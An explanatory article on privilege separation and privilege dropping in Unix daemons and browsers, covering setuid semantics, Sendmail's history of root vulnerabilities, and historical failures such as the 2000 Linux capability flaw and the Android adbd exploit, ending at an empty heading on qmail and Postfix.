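# Privilege separation and privilege dropping in Unix servers and browsers

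## What is privilege on a Unix system, and what does it mean to separate or drop it?

Privilege separation means splitting a program into two or more processes with different rights, so that an attacker who takes over one of them does not gain the rights of the others. Privilege dropping means that a running process permanently gives up rights it needed only for a while, usually at startup. Both techniques are common on Unix and its relatives, which include Linux, the BSD systems and macOS. Programmers use them mostly in daemons, the long-running background programs (such as mail, web and login servers) that take input from strangers. Web browsers also take input from strangers, and their makers have borrowed the same ideas.

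### Processes, user IDs and root

A process is a running program together with its own memory. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps each process out of the memory of the others. To reach anything outside its memory, such as a file or the network, a process has to ask the kernel through a system call. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003), which describes privilege separation in the OpenSSH login server, calls the process a protection domain because one process cannot control another, unrelated one. Privilege separation on Unix relies on this isolation between processes.

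The kernel decides what a process may do largely by comparing numbers. Each process carries a user ID and one or more group IDs, all integers, and each file has an owner, a group and a set of permissions. A new process starts with copies of its parent's IDs, according to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*. (A process in fact has a real, an effective and a saved user ID. The effective one normally governs permission checks.)

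User ID 0 belongs to root, the superuser, which is exempt from nearly all of these checks. According to the Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*, a root process can, among other things, read and change any file, alter the memory of any other process, take on any user ID and load new code into the kernel. Linux can now divide these powers, but traditionally a process has either all of them or none, with almost nothing in between. Provos and colleagues describe a kernel that "differentiates mainly between the superuser and everyone else".

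Ordinary users sometimes need to do something that only root may do. Changing your own password, for example, means writing to a file that only root can write. Unix handles this with setuid-root programs such as `passwd`. A setuid-root program is an executable file that belongs to root and has its setuid bit set, so it runs with root's rights whoever starts it. Its author has to guard against the person running it, who chooses its arguments and much of its environment.

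A process can also keep access to a file after giving up the user ID that allowed it to open the file. When a process opens a file or a network connection, the kernel checks permission and returns a small integer, called a file descriptor, which the process uses for all later reading and writing. The kernel does not normally check permission again at each read, so a process that opened a file as root can keep using it after it stops running as root. It can also send the descriptor to another process in a special control message, which gives the receiver access to a file it could not have opened itself.

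A system-call filter restricts which system calls a process can make, rather than which files it can access. On Linux, a process can use seccomp to give the kernel a small program, which the kernel runs at every system call to decide whether to allow the call, return an error or kill the process. Child processes inherit the filter. A process can add more filters, and if they return different results, the kernel applies the strictest one.

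A seccomp filter reduces how much of the Linux kernel a program can reach. The kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that filtering "isn't a sandbox", meaning the whole set of restrictions around an unprivileged process. The filter can check a system call's number and raw arguments, but it cannot follow pointers. A program passes a file name to the kernel as a pointer to text in memory, so a filter can forbid opening files altogether but cannot allow one named file and refuse another.

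### Why a server needs root at all

One reason a server may need privilege is its port number. A port number identifies the program an incoming connection is for, such as 80 for the web or 22 for the SSH remote-login protocol. Ports below 1024 are privileged, and only a privileged process may bind one, according to Arch Linux's *ip(7)*. An administrator can switch off this convention. A kernel documentation patch in Openwall's mailing-list archive (2019) describes a Linux setting that holds the first unprivileged port, 1024 by default. Setting it to 0 leaves no port privileged.

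Privilege is harder to avoid when a program has to check passwords. A Unix system stores passwords as hashes, scrambled forms that nobody can directly reverse but that anyone who holds them can use to test guesses. Older systems kept the hashes in a file that every user could read. Indiana University's *About shadow passwords* explains that this was unsafe because many people choose common words, which an attacker can often crack within a few hours. The hashes therefore moved to a separate file, `/etc/shadow`, which regular users "must not" be able to read if passwords are to stay safe, according to the Linux man-pages' *shadow(5)*. As a result, a program that reads this file to check a password needs root's rights, or something close to them.

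After a login server accepts Alice's password, it must also start a shell under Alice's user ID. Provos and colleagues note that Unix has no portable way for a process without superuser rights to change its user ID.

A server needs privilege only briefly to bind a port at startup, but it needs privilege for as long as it runs if it must check passwords and change identity. The SSH daemon also needs it to use its secret host key whenever the two ends renew their encryption keys, and to create a new terminal device whenever a client requests one. Even a plain web server may need root after startup. When a user complained that nginx's main process still ran as root, the developer Dounin (2010) replied in *Why "user" directive is not effective for master process?* that it needs root to reopen sockets on privileged ports and to upgrade the program in place.

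### What one bug in a root process costs

Most of these servers are written in C, which does little to prevent memory errors, which are reads or writes outside the memory intended for them. An integer overflow happens when the result of a calculation is too large for the bits that hold it and wraps around to a small number. The two often occur together. For example, if a program reserves memory for 2³⁰ items of 4 bytes each but computes the size in 32 bits, the correct size of 2³² bytes wraps to 0, and the program then copies items into memory it never reserved.

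The worst result is remote code execution, in which someone elsewhere on the network makes the server run instructions of their choice. In the textbook case, the program sets aside 256 bytes for the name of a web page and copies in whatever the visitor sends. A 400-byte name overwrites neighbouring data, which may include the address where the processor should continue after copying. By replacing it with a well-chosen address, the visitor can control what runs next. Compilers and kernels now make this much harder, but not impossible.

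The kernel cannot distinguish the attacker's instructions from the programmer's, because both run in the same process under the same user ID. If that ID is 0, the attacker can do everything root can, including copying the password hashes, tampering with other programs, and putting code into the kernel. Even a bug in code unrelated to privilege, such as a compression library, can give the attacker control of the machine. An attacker does not always need to run code. MIT CSAIL's lecture notes *Privilege separation in OpenSSH* also list bugs that leak a private key from memory or make a root process open the wrong file.

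According to the same notes, finding and fixing bugs is "Plan A", and it has not been enough for large programs. "Plan B" is to build systems that stay secure despite their bugs.

### Least privilege, and a confusing name

Plan B has a classic statement. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. The best known is least privilege: every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason that they give, in the part of the paper headed *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, is that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse of a privilege. (Daniel J. Bernstein, who wrote the qmail mail server, later rejected the principle.)

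Several of the other principles also matter when splitting a program. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protecting code small enough to inspect line by line. Fail-safe defaults mean refusing access unless a rule grants it, because a mistake in such a rule tends to lock someone out, which people notice quickly. Least common mechanism means having users share as few mechanisms as possible. Open design means using mechanisms that do not depend on secrecy, and psychological acceptability means designing them so that people will use them correctly.

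Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that store the result of an earlier check to save time. A Unix file descriptor is such a stored result. It makes privilege dropping practical, but it is also a hazard, since a process that gives up root while it has a sensitive file open can still access that file.

The remaining principle, "separation of privilege", differs from privilege separation. Saltzer and Schroeder mean that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, an observation they credit to R. Needham in 1973. Their examples are the bank safe-deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command. Privilege separation, as Provos and colleagues use the term, gives different parts of a program different rights and does not require two parties to agree.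 Its closer ancestor in the 1975 paper is the "protected subsystem", a set of procedures and data in its own domain that other programs can call only at designated entry points.

### Dropping, separating and confining

A small web server written in C might listen on port 80, keep a log and send out pages from one directory. It might also show private pages to people who log in with the password for their account on the machine. In the simplest design, the whole program runs as root, so an attacker who takes over the request parser (the code that reads what a visitor sends) also gains root privileges.

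The programmer's easiest improvement is to drop rights. The server starts as root, binds port 80, opens the log, and then switches permanently to an account with few rights, here called `www`, before it reads anything from a visitor. An attacker who takes over the parser still gets access to every file that `www` can read, the open log, and the listening socket, through which the attacker can send forged pages to later visitors. But the kernel will not let `www` read the password hashes or load a kernel module. How much the attacker gains depends on what the account can access. Apache, whose web server drops rights this way in its request-handling processes, recommends creating an account just for the server, with no access to files that the outside world should not see.

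The private pages have stopped working because `www` cannot read the hash file to check passwords. The programmer could restore logins by opening the file before the drop and keeping the descriptor, but the attacker's code could then read every hash through that descriptor. Dropping suits rights that a program needs only once.

If a server needs certain rights repeatedly, the programmer can split it into two processes. The monitor keeps root and never reads a visitor's request. The worker runs as `www`, parses the requests and sends the pages. When someone logs in, the worker passes the name and password to the monitor over a private socket, and the monitor returns yes or no. An attacker who takes over the parser controls the worker and can send the monitor any message at any time. The attacker can then guess passwords one by one, but an outsider could mostly have done the same over the network,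 as MIT CSAIL points out about OpenSSH. The attacker can't get the file of password hashes from the monitor, because no message requests it. Provos and colleagues make this a rule for designing the interface, so when a worker needs a digital signature, the monitor should return the signature and never the key.

The split has weak points. An attacker who controls a worker can read the password of everyone who later logs in through it, which is a good reason to start a new worker for each connection, as OpenSSH does. A memory error in the monitor's message handling still gives an attacker root, so the monitor has to be small. Changing the worker's user ID doesn't restrict its network access or resource use, so an attacker can still use it to send spam, attack other machines, or use up the machine's memory and processor time.

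Well-known web servers use a simpler split, in which the root process mostly does administrative work. Apache's main process stays root while child processes running under a less privileged account answer requests. NGINX's master process reads the configuration and manages the workers, which process requests.

Confinement restricts a program from outside without changing it. (Saltzer and Schroeder use the term more narrowly, for stopping a borrowed program from leaking the data it works on.) An administrator might run the original one-process server under a system-call filter, or under a policy that lists the files it may open. An attacker who takes over the parser is still root by user ID, but the kernel refuses whatever the policy leaves out, such as loading a kernel module or starting another program. However, the policy has to permit everything the server does for any user, and the attacker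 can do all of it too. For example, the attacker can read the hash file, because the server reads it to check passwords.

Provos and colleagues regard this as the basic limit on confining any service that authenticates users. The server records whether a visitor has logged in in its own memory, which a policy outside the server cannot access, so the policy cannot restrict private pages to logged-in visitors. The monitor can, provided that it checks the password itself and keeps the result in its own memory.

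These methods can be combined, and confinement works better on a program that has already been split. The `www` worker receives its connections through a socket that is already open and reaches the monitor through another, so it doesn't need to open outgoing connections. A filter on the worker can forbid them, which closes the route to other machines that changing the user ID left open.

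## Why did Sendmail keep giving attackers root?

Sendmail is a mail transfer agent, a program that moves mail between machines and passes incoming messages to local delivery. Eric Allman wrote the first version at Berkeley in 1980, and it became the most widely used mail server on the internet. For much of its history, one large program running as root handled most of Sendmail's tasks, including reading messages from strangers. A mistake in almost any part of that program could therefore give an attacker control of the whole machine.

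### How one program came to do so much

The first version of Sendmail, delivermail, made no network connections. According to Allman, in *Sendmail*, it only passed each message to another program that could reach the right network, then exited. In November 1981 he began adding SMTP, the protocol that mail servers use to exchange messages. He first considered writing a separate SMTP program with its own queue, which would call Sendmail only to work out where a message should go.

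SMTP made that awkward. It has commands for checking that an address exists (VRFY) and for listing the members of a mailing list (EXPN), and both needed Sendmail's address parser and its table of aliases. Allman also wanted the server to reject an unknown recipient at once, rather than accept the message and send back a failure notice later. A separate program would have had to exchange a lot of detail with Sendmail, and the usual Unix channels between two such programs, command lines and numeric exit codes, could not carry it. So he put SMTP and the queue inside Sendmail. (Most sites have since turned off VRFY and EXPN, because spammers used them to collect addresses.)

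The combined program accepted connections, parsed addresses, managed the queue and started other programs to deliver the mail. It also interpreted a configuration file that Allman describes as really a programming language, with subroutines and loops. Delivery agents such as `/bin/mail` usually write to the mailboxes, although Sendmail can write directly to files when necessary, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly.

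Sendmail's *SECURITY* guide gives four reasons why the program needs root:

- to bind port 25, the SMTP port
- to start the local delivery agent as root or as another user
- to read users' forwarding files
- to put mail that local users submit from the command line into the queue

The executable was setuid-root to support command-line submission, so local users could attack it as well as strangers on the network. None of the four reasons for running as root involved parsing addresses, so the parser had root privileges only because it shared a process with code that needed them.

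### What went wrong, from 1988 to 2006

On 2 November 1988 the Morris worm began to spread between Unix machines, eventually reaching thousands. It spread partly through Sendmail's debug command, which let a remote sender name a program as the recipient of a message. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, explains that testers used the command to check the mail system, and that many vendors and administrators left it on because Sendmail was so hard to configure. According to *Sendmail Debug Mode*, an analysis of the worm on MIT's website, several people had told Berkeley about the unsafe default during the previous release of its Unix, but the next release still had it.

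This was an unsafe default rather than a memory error, and it did not give the worm root. Seibel (1988) wrote on a mailing list that anyone who knew about the hole could have done anything to a machine. He then corrected himself, saying that the bug more likely gave access to a lesser account such as `daemon`.

Later flaws were often worse. In November 1993 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which publishes security warnings, advised sites to treat every implementation of Sendmail as vulnerable. No vendor yet had a patch that fully fixed the problem, according to CERT/CC's *Sendmail Vulnerability* (1993).

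In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) counts fourteen Sendmail security holes announced in 1996 and 1997, after which he stopped counting. Bernstein wrote a rival mailer, but his list of *Sendmail disasters* relies largely on Allman's own release notes. Not every hole on the list gave an attacker root. Because of one logic error, which Allman fixed in June 1997, Sendmail stored the status of remote machines under the wrong name. Outsiders could use this error to make a server bounce mail addressed to a target of their choice.

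In 2003 Mark Dowd found a buffer overflow in the Sendmail code that extracts addresses from message headers. An attacker could gain the privileges of the Sendmail daemon, "typically root", according to CERT/CC's *Remote Buffer Overflow in Sendmail* (2003). The contents of a message triggered the flaw, so mail servers without the flaw could still relay the message to a vulnerable machine inside an organisation's network.

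The code that Dowd attacked only has to read one message and produce one address. Bernstein points out that if it ran in an environment that allowed nothing else, an attacker who took it over could only choose which address it produced. The sender of a message can already do that, so the bug would no longer be a security hole.

The 2006 flaw was a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of events. The kernel can interrupt a process with a signal, for example when a timer runs out, and the process then jumps to code called a signal handler. If the signal arrives while the program is changing its data, the handler can corrupt that data. US-CERT's *Sendmail Race Condition Vulnerability* (2006) traces the flaw to how Sendmail handled signals when a connection timed out. An attacker without an account on the machine could run code with Sendmail's privileges, and could take complete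 control of the machine if Sendmail was running as root.

Bounds checking would have stopped the 2003 overflow, but not the debug command, the misfiled status or the race. Running the network-facing code without root would have fixed none of these errors, but it would have made the overflow and the race less damaging.

### The `.forward` file

Users can put a `.forward` file in their home directory to forward incoming mail to another address or run a program, such as one that sends automatic holiday replies. Dean (1995), in a NetBSD mailing-list discussion of how to end Sendmail's security problems, called running arbitrary programs when mail arrives "inherently a very risky proposition" on Unix.

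Suppose Alice's `.forward` is a link to a secret file belonging to Bob. If a process running as Alice tries to read it, the kernel blocks the attempt. Sendmail, running as root, can read it, so Sendmail itself has to check whether Alice is allowed to. It then extracts her delivery instructions and records that they came from her, possibly in a queue file that it will read later. When it runs a program named in those instructions, it has to rely on that record to choose the right user ID.

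Bernstein says this is a considerable amount of code, including the whole source file `safefile.c`, and that it has had quite a few bugs. He had seen the effects himself about twenty years earlier, while using Ultrix, a Unix system. His `.forward` ran a program that created a file, and when he looked through thousands of these files, he found that Sendmail had occasionally run the program under someone else's user ID.

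All this code repeats work that the kernel already does. Bernstein's qmail instead starts a separate process under Alice's user ID before opening her file. The kernel then refuses access to Bob's file, and any program that Alice names automatically runs as Alice. This requires an extra process for each delivery, but it avoids the system calls that Sendmail makes to check permissions. Some part of the mail system still needs root to start a process as Alice, but that part can be short and does not have to parse the message.

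Sendmail instead added more checks. Allman recalls an administrator who let every user write to `/etc`, then blamed Sendmail when someone replaced the password file. Incidents like this led the developers to make Sendmail inspect the ownership and permissions of the files and directories it used. The checks were so strict that the developers had to add an option, `DontBlameSendmail`, to turn some of them off.

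### Attempts at repair

Dropping root after startup is harder for a mail server that delivers to local users than for a simple web server. O'Reilly explains that if Sendmail runs as the unprivileged user `nobody`, then `nobody` has to own the mail queue. The programs in users' `.forward` files also run as `nobody`, so any user can modify the queue.

*Sendmail Without the Superuser* (Carson, 1993) reports a more thorough attempt at IBM. Carson modified Sendmail and the other parts of an ordinary Unix mail system so that no mail code ran as root or under a system ID. A machine that handled only local mail needed no special privileges. Even his most complex configuration, which carried network mail on a system that separates data by security level, needed very few. Carson said the changes should greatly limit what an attacker could do with the security holes, but he did not claim to have removed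 them.

Others wanted to break the program up. Todd (1994) argued on the Bugtraq security mailing list for smaller and simpler modules. The module that helped with local delivery would need root to run as the recipient, but the code for sending mail over SMTP and choosing routes would not. Guptill (1997), an administrator, ran Sendmail without root on Solaris and Linux and let inetd, a general-purpose program that listens for connections, start it whenever mail arrived. He claimed, from experience rather than a count of the holes, that running without root eliminated the vast majority of Sendmail's vulnerabilities or made them considerably less dangerous.

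In version 8.12, Sendmail's developers split off the program that accepts mail submitted from the command line. According to FreeBSD (2002), this program now runs set-group-ID instead of setuid-root, which means it has the rights of a particular group, here one that can write to a separate queue for submitted mail. It passes each message over SMTP to the full mail server, and keeps it in the queue if the server is unavailable. As a result, even a machine that takes no mail from outside normally needs a Sendmail daemon listening for its own users.

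The split protected against local users who attacked the setuid-root program, but the daemon still usually ran as root. Dowd's overflow therefore affected version 8.12 as well as older ones. To reduce the damage from an attack, CERT/CC advised administrators who could not patch immediately to set the `RunAsUser` option, which makes Sendmail run under another account. Pomeranz, a security consultant, notes that running the daemon without root works well on relays, which only pass mail from one machine to another and are often the servers most exposed to attack. Local delivery remained the obstacle to running it without root on other servers.

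That obstacle has shrunk, because on most systems a mailbox no longer corresponds to a Unix account. Allman says Sendmail at such sites needs root only to open port 25 and can give it up before it processes a connection. In 2000, however, a flaw in the Linux kernel stopped Sendmail from dropping root. If he were designing Sendmail today, he would keep the queue in the main program and move both SMTP sending and receiving into other processes. This is close to the separate SMTP program he considered in 1981.

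### How much was the structure to blame?

Sendmail's structure explains why so many of its bugs gave attackers root better than it explains why there were so many bugs. Sendmail was large and growing. By Bernstein's measure, it grew 30 percent, from 178,375 words of code in March 1996 to 232,188 in May 1998. It was also old. Allman says that the early versions were far too trusting, like most network software of the time, and that he would now avoid C's usual way of storing text, which marks the end of a string but does not record its length.

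Popularity and scrutiny also affected how many holes people found. Internet Security Systems' *Remote Sendmail Header Processing Vulnerability* (2003), which announced Dowd's flaw, reports that Sendmail handled 50 to 75 percent of all internet email. It lists vulnerable versions as old as 5.79. Allman replaced that series with version 8 in 1993, so the flaw had probably gone unreported for about ten years. After the announcement, other discoveries soon followed. CERT/CC published a second overflow in address parsing later the same month, and Michal Zalewski found another by September. Spafford had described something similar in 1989, when people found more flaws in Sendmail after the worm drew attention to it. A less popular mailer might have had just as many bugs that nobody looked for.

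Small programs had serious bugs too. The Morris worm also got in through the finger daemon, which looks up information about users and reads only one line of input. The worm overflowed the buffer that held that line.

The 2006 race condition shows more clearly what root contributed, because the code and the bug were the same everywhere. An attacker could take over the machine if Sendmail ran as root, but otherwise got only the rights of the account it ran under. Those rights could still matter a great deal. Allman notes that even a separate non-root account for Sendmail would have access to the state of every message. Dean thought that getting any shell at all on the Unix systems of 1995 was "most of the battle", because their security was so weak.

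Exim, a mailer that Philip Hazel began writing in 1995, also keeps much of its work in one large setuid-root program, though it gives up root for some tasks. In May 2021 the security company Qualys announced 21 flaws in Exim, which it called 21Nails. Remote attackers could exploit ten of them, and Qualys found that an attacker with no account could combine several to gain root. This structure therefore proved dangerous in Exim as well as in Sendmail. But Exim was also old, popular and written in C, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the danger came from its structure.

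## How does a process give up root for good, and how does that fail?

Running a server without root, or dropping root after startup, works only if the process can give up root completely. On Unix this means removing user ID 0 from three places, using system calls that behave differently on different systems. The programmers of qmail-verify, an add-on to the qmail mail server, made the simplest mistake, which is to leave this step out. Most of the other mistakes are in programs that try to drop root but can still regain it.

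### Three user IDs and four calls

Each process has an effective, a real and a saved user ID. The effective ID governs most permission checks. The real ID identifies the owner of the process, usually the person who started it. The saved ID holds an earlier value that the process may return to. If Alice, whose user ID is 1000, starts a setuid-root program, the process has a real ID of 1000 and effective and saved IDs of 0. A daemon that starts at boot typically has 0 for all three.

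The saved ID lets a process drop root temporarily. Early Unix had only the real and effective IDs, as Chen, Wagner and Dean explain in *Setuid Demystified* (2002), and a process that removed root from its effective ID could not restore it later. System V, AT&T's line of Unix, added the saved ID, while the BSD line let a process swap its two existing IDs. Modern systems inherited calls from both lines, and some added `setresuid`, which sets all three IDs directly. These are the rules on Linux:

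| Call | If the effective ID is 0 | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| `setuid(u)` | Sets all three IDs to `u` | Sets only the effective ID, to the current real or saved ID |
| `seteuid(e)` | Sets the effective ID to any value | Sets the effective ID to any of the three current IDs |
| `setreuid(r, e)` | Sets the real and effective IDs to any values, and sometimes changes the saved ID | Sets them to certain current IDs, and sometimes changes the saved ID |
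| `setresuid(r, e, s)` | Sets each ID to any value | Sets each ID to any of the three current IDs |

To drop root permanently, a process has to remove 0 from its real, effective and saved user IDs, because it can use any 0 that remains to regain root. `setuid` changes all three IDs if the process's effective user ID is 0, but otherwise it changes only the effective ID. It returns the same success code in both cases.

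Suppose Alice's setuid-root program drops root for a while to read one of her files, and later tries to drop it for good:

| Step | Real | Effective | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice starts the program | 1000 | 0 | 0 |
| The program calls `seteuid(1000)` to read her file | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| The program calls `setuid(1000)` to drop root permanently | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| An attacker takes over the program and calls `seteuid(0)` | 1000 | 0 | 0 |

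The `setuid` call succeeds but changes nothing, because the effective ID is already 1000 and the process no longer counts as root. On FreeBSD the same call also clears the saved ID, so a programmer who tests there will not see the problem. `setresuid(1000, 1000, 1000)` works on both systems.

### Mapping the rules by experiment

Because the manuals were often incomplete or wrong, Chen and colleagues modelled each kernel's actual behaviour as a finite state machine, in which each combination of IDs is a state and each call moves the process from one state to another. Three 32-bit IDs give 2⁹⁶ states, far too many to try. But in the kernel source, these calls only compare IDs with each other or with zero, copy them, or set them to zero, so the kernel treats user 100 and user 200 alike. The model therefore needs only eight states for a program that uses root and one other account.

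For each state and each possible call, a test program running as root then created a child process, set the child's IDs, made the call in the child, and recorded the resulting IDs. This took only a few seconds per model. The researchers used the results to correct several mistakes in a model they had built by reading the source. The method assumes that nothing else changes the IDs during a call, which may not hold in a program with several threads.

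"Setuid Demystified" compared Linux 2.4.18, Solaris 8 and FreeBSD 4.4, and traced much of the confusion over `setuid` to POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems. Under POSIX, `setuid` changes all of a process's user IDs only if the process has "appropriate privileges", a phrase each system defines for itself. Solaris required an effective ID of 0, while FreeBSD also accepted any process that passed `setuid` its current effective ID.

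A call can fail even when a process requests the effective user ID it already has. For a process with a real ID of 100, an effective ID of 200 and a saved ID of 100, `setuid(200)` succeeds on FreeBSD but fails on Linux and Solaris. `seteuid(200)` fails on FreeBSD but succeeds on the other two.

The model also exposed a bug in Linux, which gives each process an additional user ID, the filesystem ID, for file access. This ID normally follows the effective ID. The kernel developers intended it to be 0 only when the real, effective or saved ID was also 0, so that programs written for other systems could ignore it. But `setresuid` updated it only when the effective ID changed. A root process could change its real and effective IDs, set the filesystem ID back to 0, and then change its saved ID. It would then have root's access to files even though none of the other three IDs was 0. The Linux developers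 confirmed the bug.

Chen and colleagues advise programmers to use `setresuid` wherever it exists and to avoid `setuid`. They say that after a drop, a program should check the return code, read its IDs back, and confirm that an attempt to regain root fails. They also wrote simpler functions for dropping and restoring privilege, and found that these could replace all fifteen ID-changing calls in OpenSSH 2.5.2. According to OpenBSD, which maintains OpenSSH, its developers later followed the paper's recommendations. After a drop, OpenSSH tries to restore the old user ID and exits if the attempt succeeds.

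### Why groups have to go first

A process has real, effective and saved group IDs as well, and a list of supplementary groups, which are the other groups it belongs to. A daemon that changes only its user ID keeps root's group memberships. On Linux, a root daemon can drop everything in this order:

```
if (setgroups(0, NULL) != 0) abort();
if (setresgid(gid, gid, gid) != 0) abort();
if (setresuid(uid, uid, uid) != 0) abort();
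if (setresuid(-1, 0, -1) == 0) abort();
```

The calls empty the supplementary group list, then change the three group IDs and the three user IDs. The last line tries to set the effective user ID back to 0 (-1 leaves an ID unchanged) and stops the program if that succeeds. A careful program also reads back all its IDs and groups, because this test would not detect a leftover group.

A process needs to drop its group privileges before it gives up root's user ID, because the power to change groups comes from an effective *user* ID of 0. An effective group ID of 0 does not give it that power, contrary to the `setgid` manual page in Red Hat Linux 7.2. A process that gives up root's user ID first can no longer change its supplementary groups, and may be unable to remove a privileged group from its saved group ID.

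Sendmail 8.12.0 had a related bug. Its developers had just made the command-line program set-group-ID instead of setuid-root, as part of the split described earlier. Before acting on a user's instructions, the program's existing code called `setgid(getgid())` to give up the mail group permanently. That call would have worked when the program was setuid-root, but without root's effective user ID it changed only the effective group ID and left the mail group in the saved one. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who took over the program could restore the group and write to the mail queue.

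The functions that Chen and colleagues proposed handled only user IDs. *The Murky Issue of Changing Process Identity* (Tsafrir, da Silva and Wagner, 2008) extended them to groups, including supplementary groups. The extended functions set the supplementary groups before the group ID because FreeBSD stored the effective group ID as the first entry in the supplementary list. Setting the list afterwards could overwrite the group ID the program had just chosen.

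After dropping privileges, a program also has no portable way to check whether its effective group ID is really on its supplementary group list, because POSIX lets a system include that ID when it reports the list. The code by Tsafrir and colleagues accepts the list with or without that ID, which they admit is not completely safe. On AIX, IBM's Unix, a process without root could change only its effective IDs, so it could not drop privileges permanently.

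To show that the problem was common, Tsafrir and colleagues looked for a new vulnerability and found one in the first program they examined, the Exim mail server. Exim's function for permanently changing identity used `setuid`, even though Exim could call the function when its effective ID was not 0. In that case, the old ID remained available on Linux, Solaris and AIX, and an attacker who took over Exim could use it to access all the mail on the system. Reading the IDs back after the change would have caught the mistake.

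Tsafrir and colleagues recommend that a program abort if any step fails, because continuing with a half-changed identity is dangerous. They tested their code on four systems but still advised developers not to rely on it until others had reviewed it. In *The UNIX Process Identity Crisis*, Dittmer later asked whether POSIX is as broken as earlier work suggested and disputed some of that work's claims.

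### The Linux flaw of 2000

The kernel flaw that stopped Sendmail from dropping root in 2000 also defeated programs that checked whether `setuid` succeeded. Linux had begun to divide root's power into separate privileges called capabilities. One of these, `CAP_SETUID`, lets a process change its user IDs freely, and a setuid-root program normally starts with it. *Sendmail & procmail local root exploits on Linux kernel up to 2.2.16pre5* (Purczynski, 2000) describes how an ordinary user could limit the capabilities that later programs would receive, then start a setuid-root program without `CAP_SETUID`, leaving it unable to drop its privileges.

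If Alice started Sendmail this way, its real ID was 1000 and its effective and saved IDs were 0, as usual, but the process lacked `CAP_SETUID`. Sendmail then called `setuid(getuid())` to become Alice permanently. Without the capability, the kernel applied the rule for ordinary users. It changed the effective ID to 1000, left the saved ID at 0, and reported success. If Alice could then run her own code inside Sendmail, for example through a memory error, that code could set the effective ID back to 0.

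Sendmail's advisory (2000) explains that the call succeeded, so checking the return value was not enough. Alan Cox, who fixed the kernel, told LinuxSecurity the same thing in *linux kernel security bug discovered*. An early report by van Dijk (2000), *local root on linux 2.2.15*, had said that the call failed. Procmail, which delivers mail to local users, was easier to attack. Users can name a program in their `.procmailrc` file for procmail to run, and Purczynski (2000), in a reply to van Dijk, warned that procmail might run that program as root. An attacker would not need a memory error, because procmail runs such programs by design.

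Linux 2.2.16 fixed the flaw. As a workaround, Sendmail 8.10.2 calls `setuid(0)` after dropping root and stops if the call succeeds, since it should fail. The advisory attributed the problem to Linux, not Sendmail. Chen and colleagues also blame the double meaning of `setuid`, and note that `setresuid` would have avoided the vulnerability. With that call, Sendmail could have set all three IDs to 1000 even without the capability, because 1000 was already its real ID.

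### When `setuid` fails and nobody checks

Administrators can limit how many processes a user may run, so that a runaway program does not bring down the machine. Linux originally did not apply this limit when a root process switched to another user. A web server's helper program could therefore set a limit, start processes as root, and switch them to a user who was already over it. *RLIMIT NPROC fixes.patch* (2003) made `setuid` fail if the new user had reached the limit.

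Many programmers had assumed that `setuid` could not fail for root and did not check its result, so when it did fail, their programs carried on as root. Solar Designer (2011) listed several recent examples in the mailing-list thread *move RLIMIT_NPROC check from set_user() to do_execve_common()*. In one, from the libgnomesu package, two cooperating users could easily run any command as root. He had limited users on his own machine to 200 processes to guard against crashes, and observed that with the 2003 check this limit would have made a break-in more likely.

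The best-known case was in the Android Debug Bridge daemon, adbd, which lets a computer run commands on a connected phone. It started as root and then switched to a restricted account called `shell`, without checking whether `setuid` had worked. An attacker with access to the `shell` account could start processes until the account reached its process limit, then make adbd restart. The new adbd started as root, failed to switch to `shell`, and gave the attacker a root shell.

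*RageAgainstTheCage adb* (Thomas, 2013) credits Sebastian Krahmer with the discovery and dates it to 21 August 2010. The developers fixed the source code six days later, but phones with older versions stayed vulnerable. In March 2011, the mobile security company Lookout (2011) reported that the DroidDream malware tried this exploit if another one failed. Google (2011) removed the malicious apps from its store and from infected phones, and said Android 2.2.2 and later were not vulnerable. It believed the attackers had obtained only device identifiers and version numbers, although they could have reached other data. Android's zygote, the process that starts apps, had a similar bug until version 2.3. According to an exploit note hosted by the hacker group THC, an app could exploit it even with debugging turned off.

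In 2011 the Linux developers changed the kernel instead of waiting for every program to add the missing check. Linus Torvalds at first wanted to remove the limit check from `setuid` entirely, as Kulikov reports in *RLIMIT_NPROC check in set_user()* (2011). Kulikov replied that people also used the process limit to cap resources such as memory. His patch (2011) lets `setuid` succeed but marks the process as over the limit, and a later call to `execve` fails if the user is still over the limit. Most daemons that start programs for users call `setuid` and then `execve`, so the limit still applies to them, but any failure comes after they have given up root. Neil Brown reasoned in the same thread (2011) that it is safer for a process to fail when it tries to use its reduced privileges than to fail to reduce them.

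The change broke at least one program, which had relied on the error from `setuid` to slow itself down and could now grow out of control. In *setuid and RLIMIT_NPROC and 3.1+*, Torvalds (2012) suggested a compromise in which `setuid` would fail only at the higher of a user's two process limits. Biederman's *RLIMIT_NPROC in ucounts fixups* (2022) later repaired a regression in how the kernel enforced the limit. Programs still need to check the result of `setuid`, because Kulikov's patch removed only one cause of failure. The call can also fail if the kernel cannot allocate its record for the new user.

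### What survives a correct drop

A process that drops root can still use the files it already has open, and its file descriptors normally stay open when it runs a new program. Suppose a root daemon opens `/etc/shadow` and then creates a child process, which drops root and runs a helper program. The helper inherits the open file even if its code never uses it, and an attacker who takes over the helper can read the file.

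Programmers call this a leaked descriptor. They can prevent it by opening sensitive files with the close-on-exec flag, which makes the kernel close them when the process runs a new program. A process that drops root but keeps running the same program has to close those files itself. It must also keep open any descriptors it still needs, such as a web server's listening socket.

Dropping root does not erase secrets from memory. If a daemon reads a private key as root and then creates a child process, the child gets a copy of the key. Running a new program in the child replaces that memory. Otherwise the programmer has to overwrite the key with a function such as `explicit_bzero`, because a compiler may remove an ordinary overwrite if the program never reads that memory again.

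Tsafrir and colleagues warn that another thread or a signal handler might also interfere with a drop by running while the process's identity is only partly changed. They advise programmers to suspend other threads and block signals until the change is complete. Their code does not handle Linux capabilities, so a program that uses them has to handle them separately.

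## How do qmail and Postfix divide the work of a mail server?

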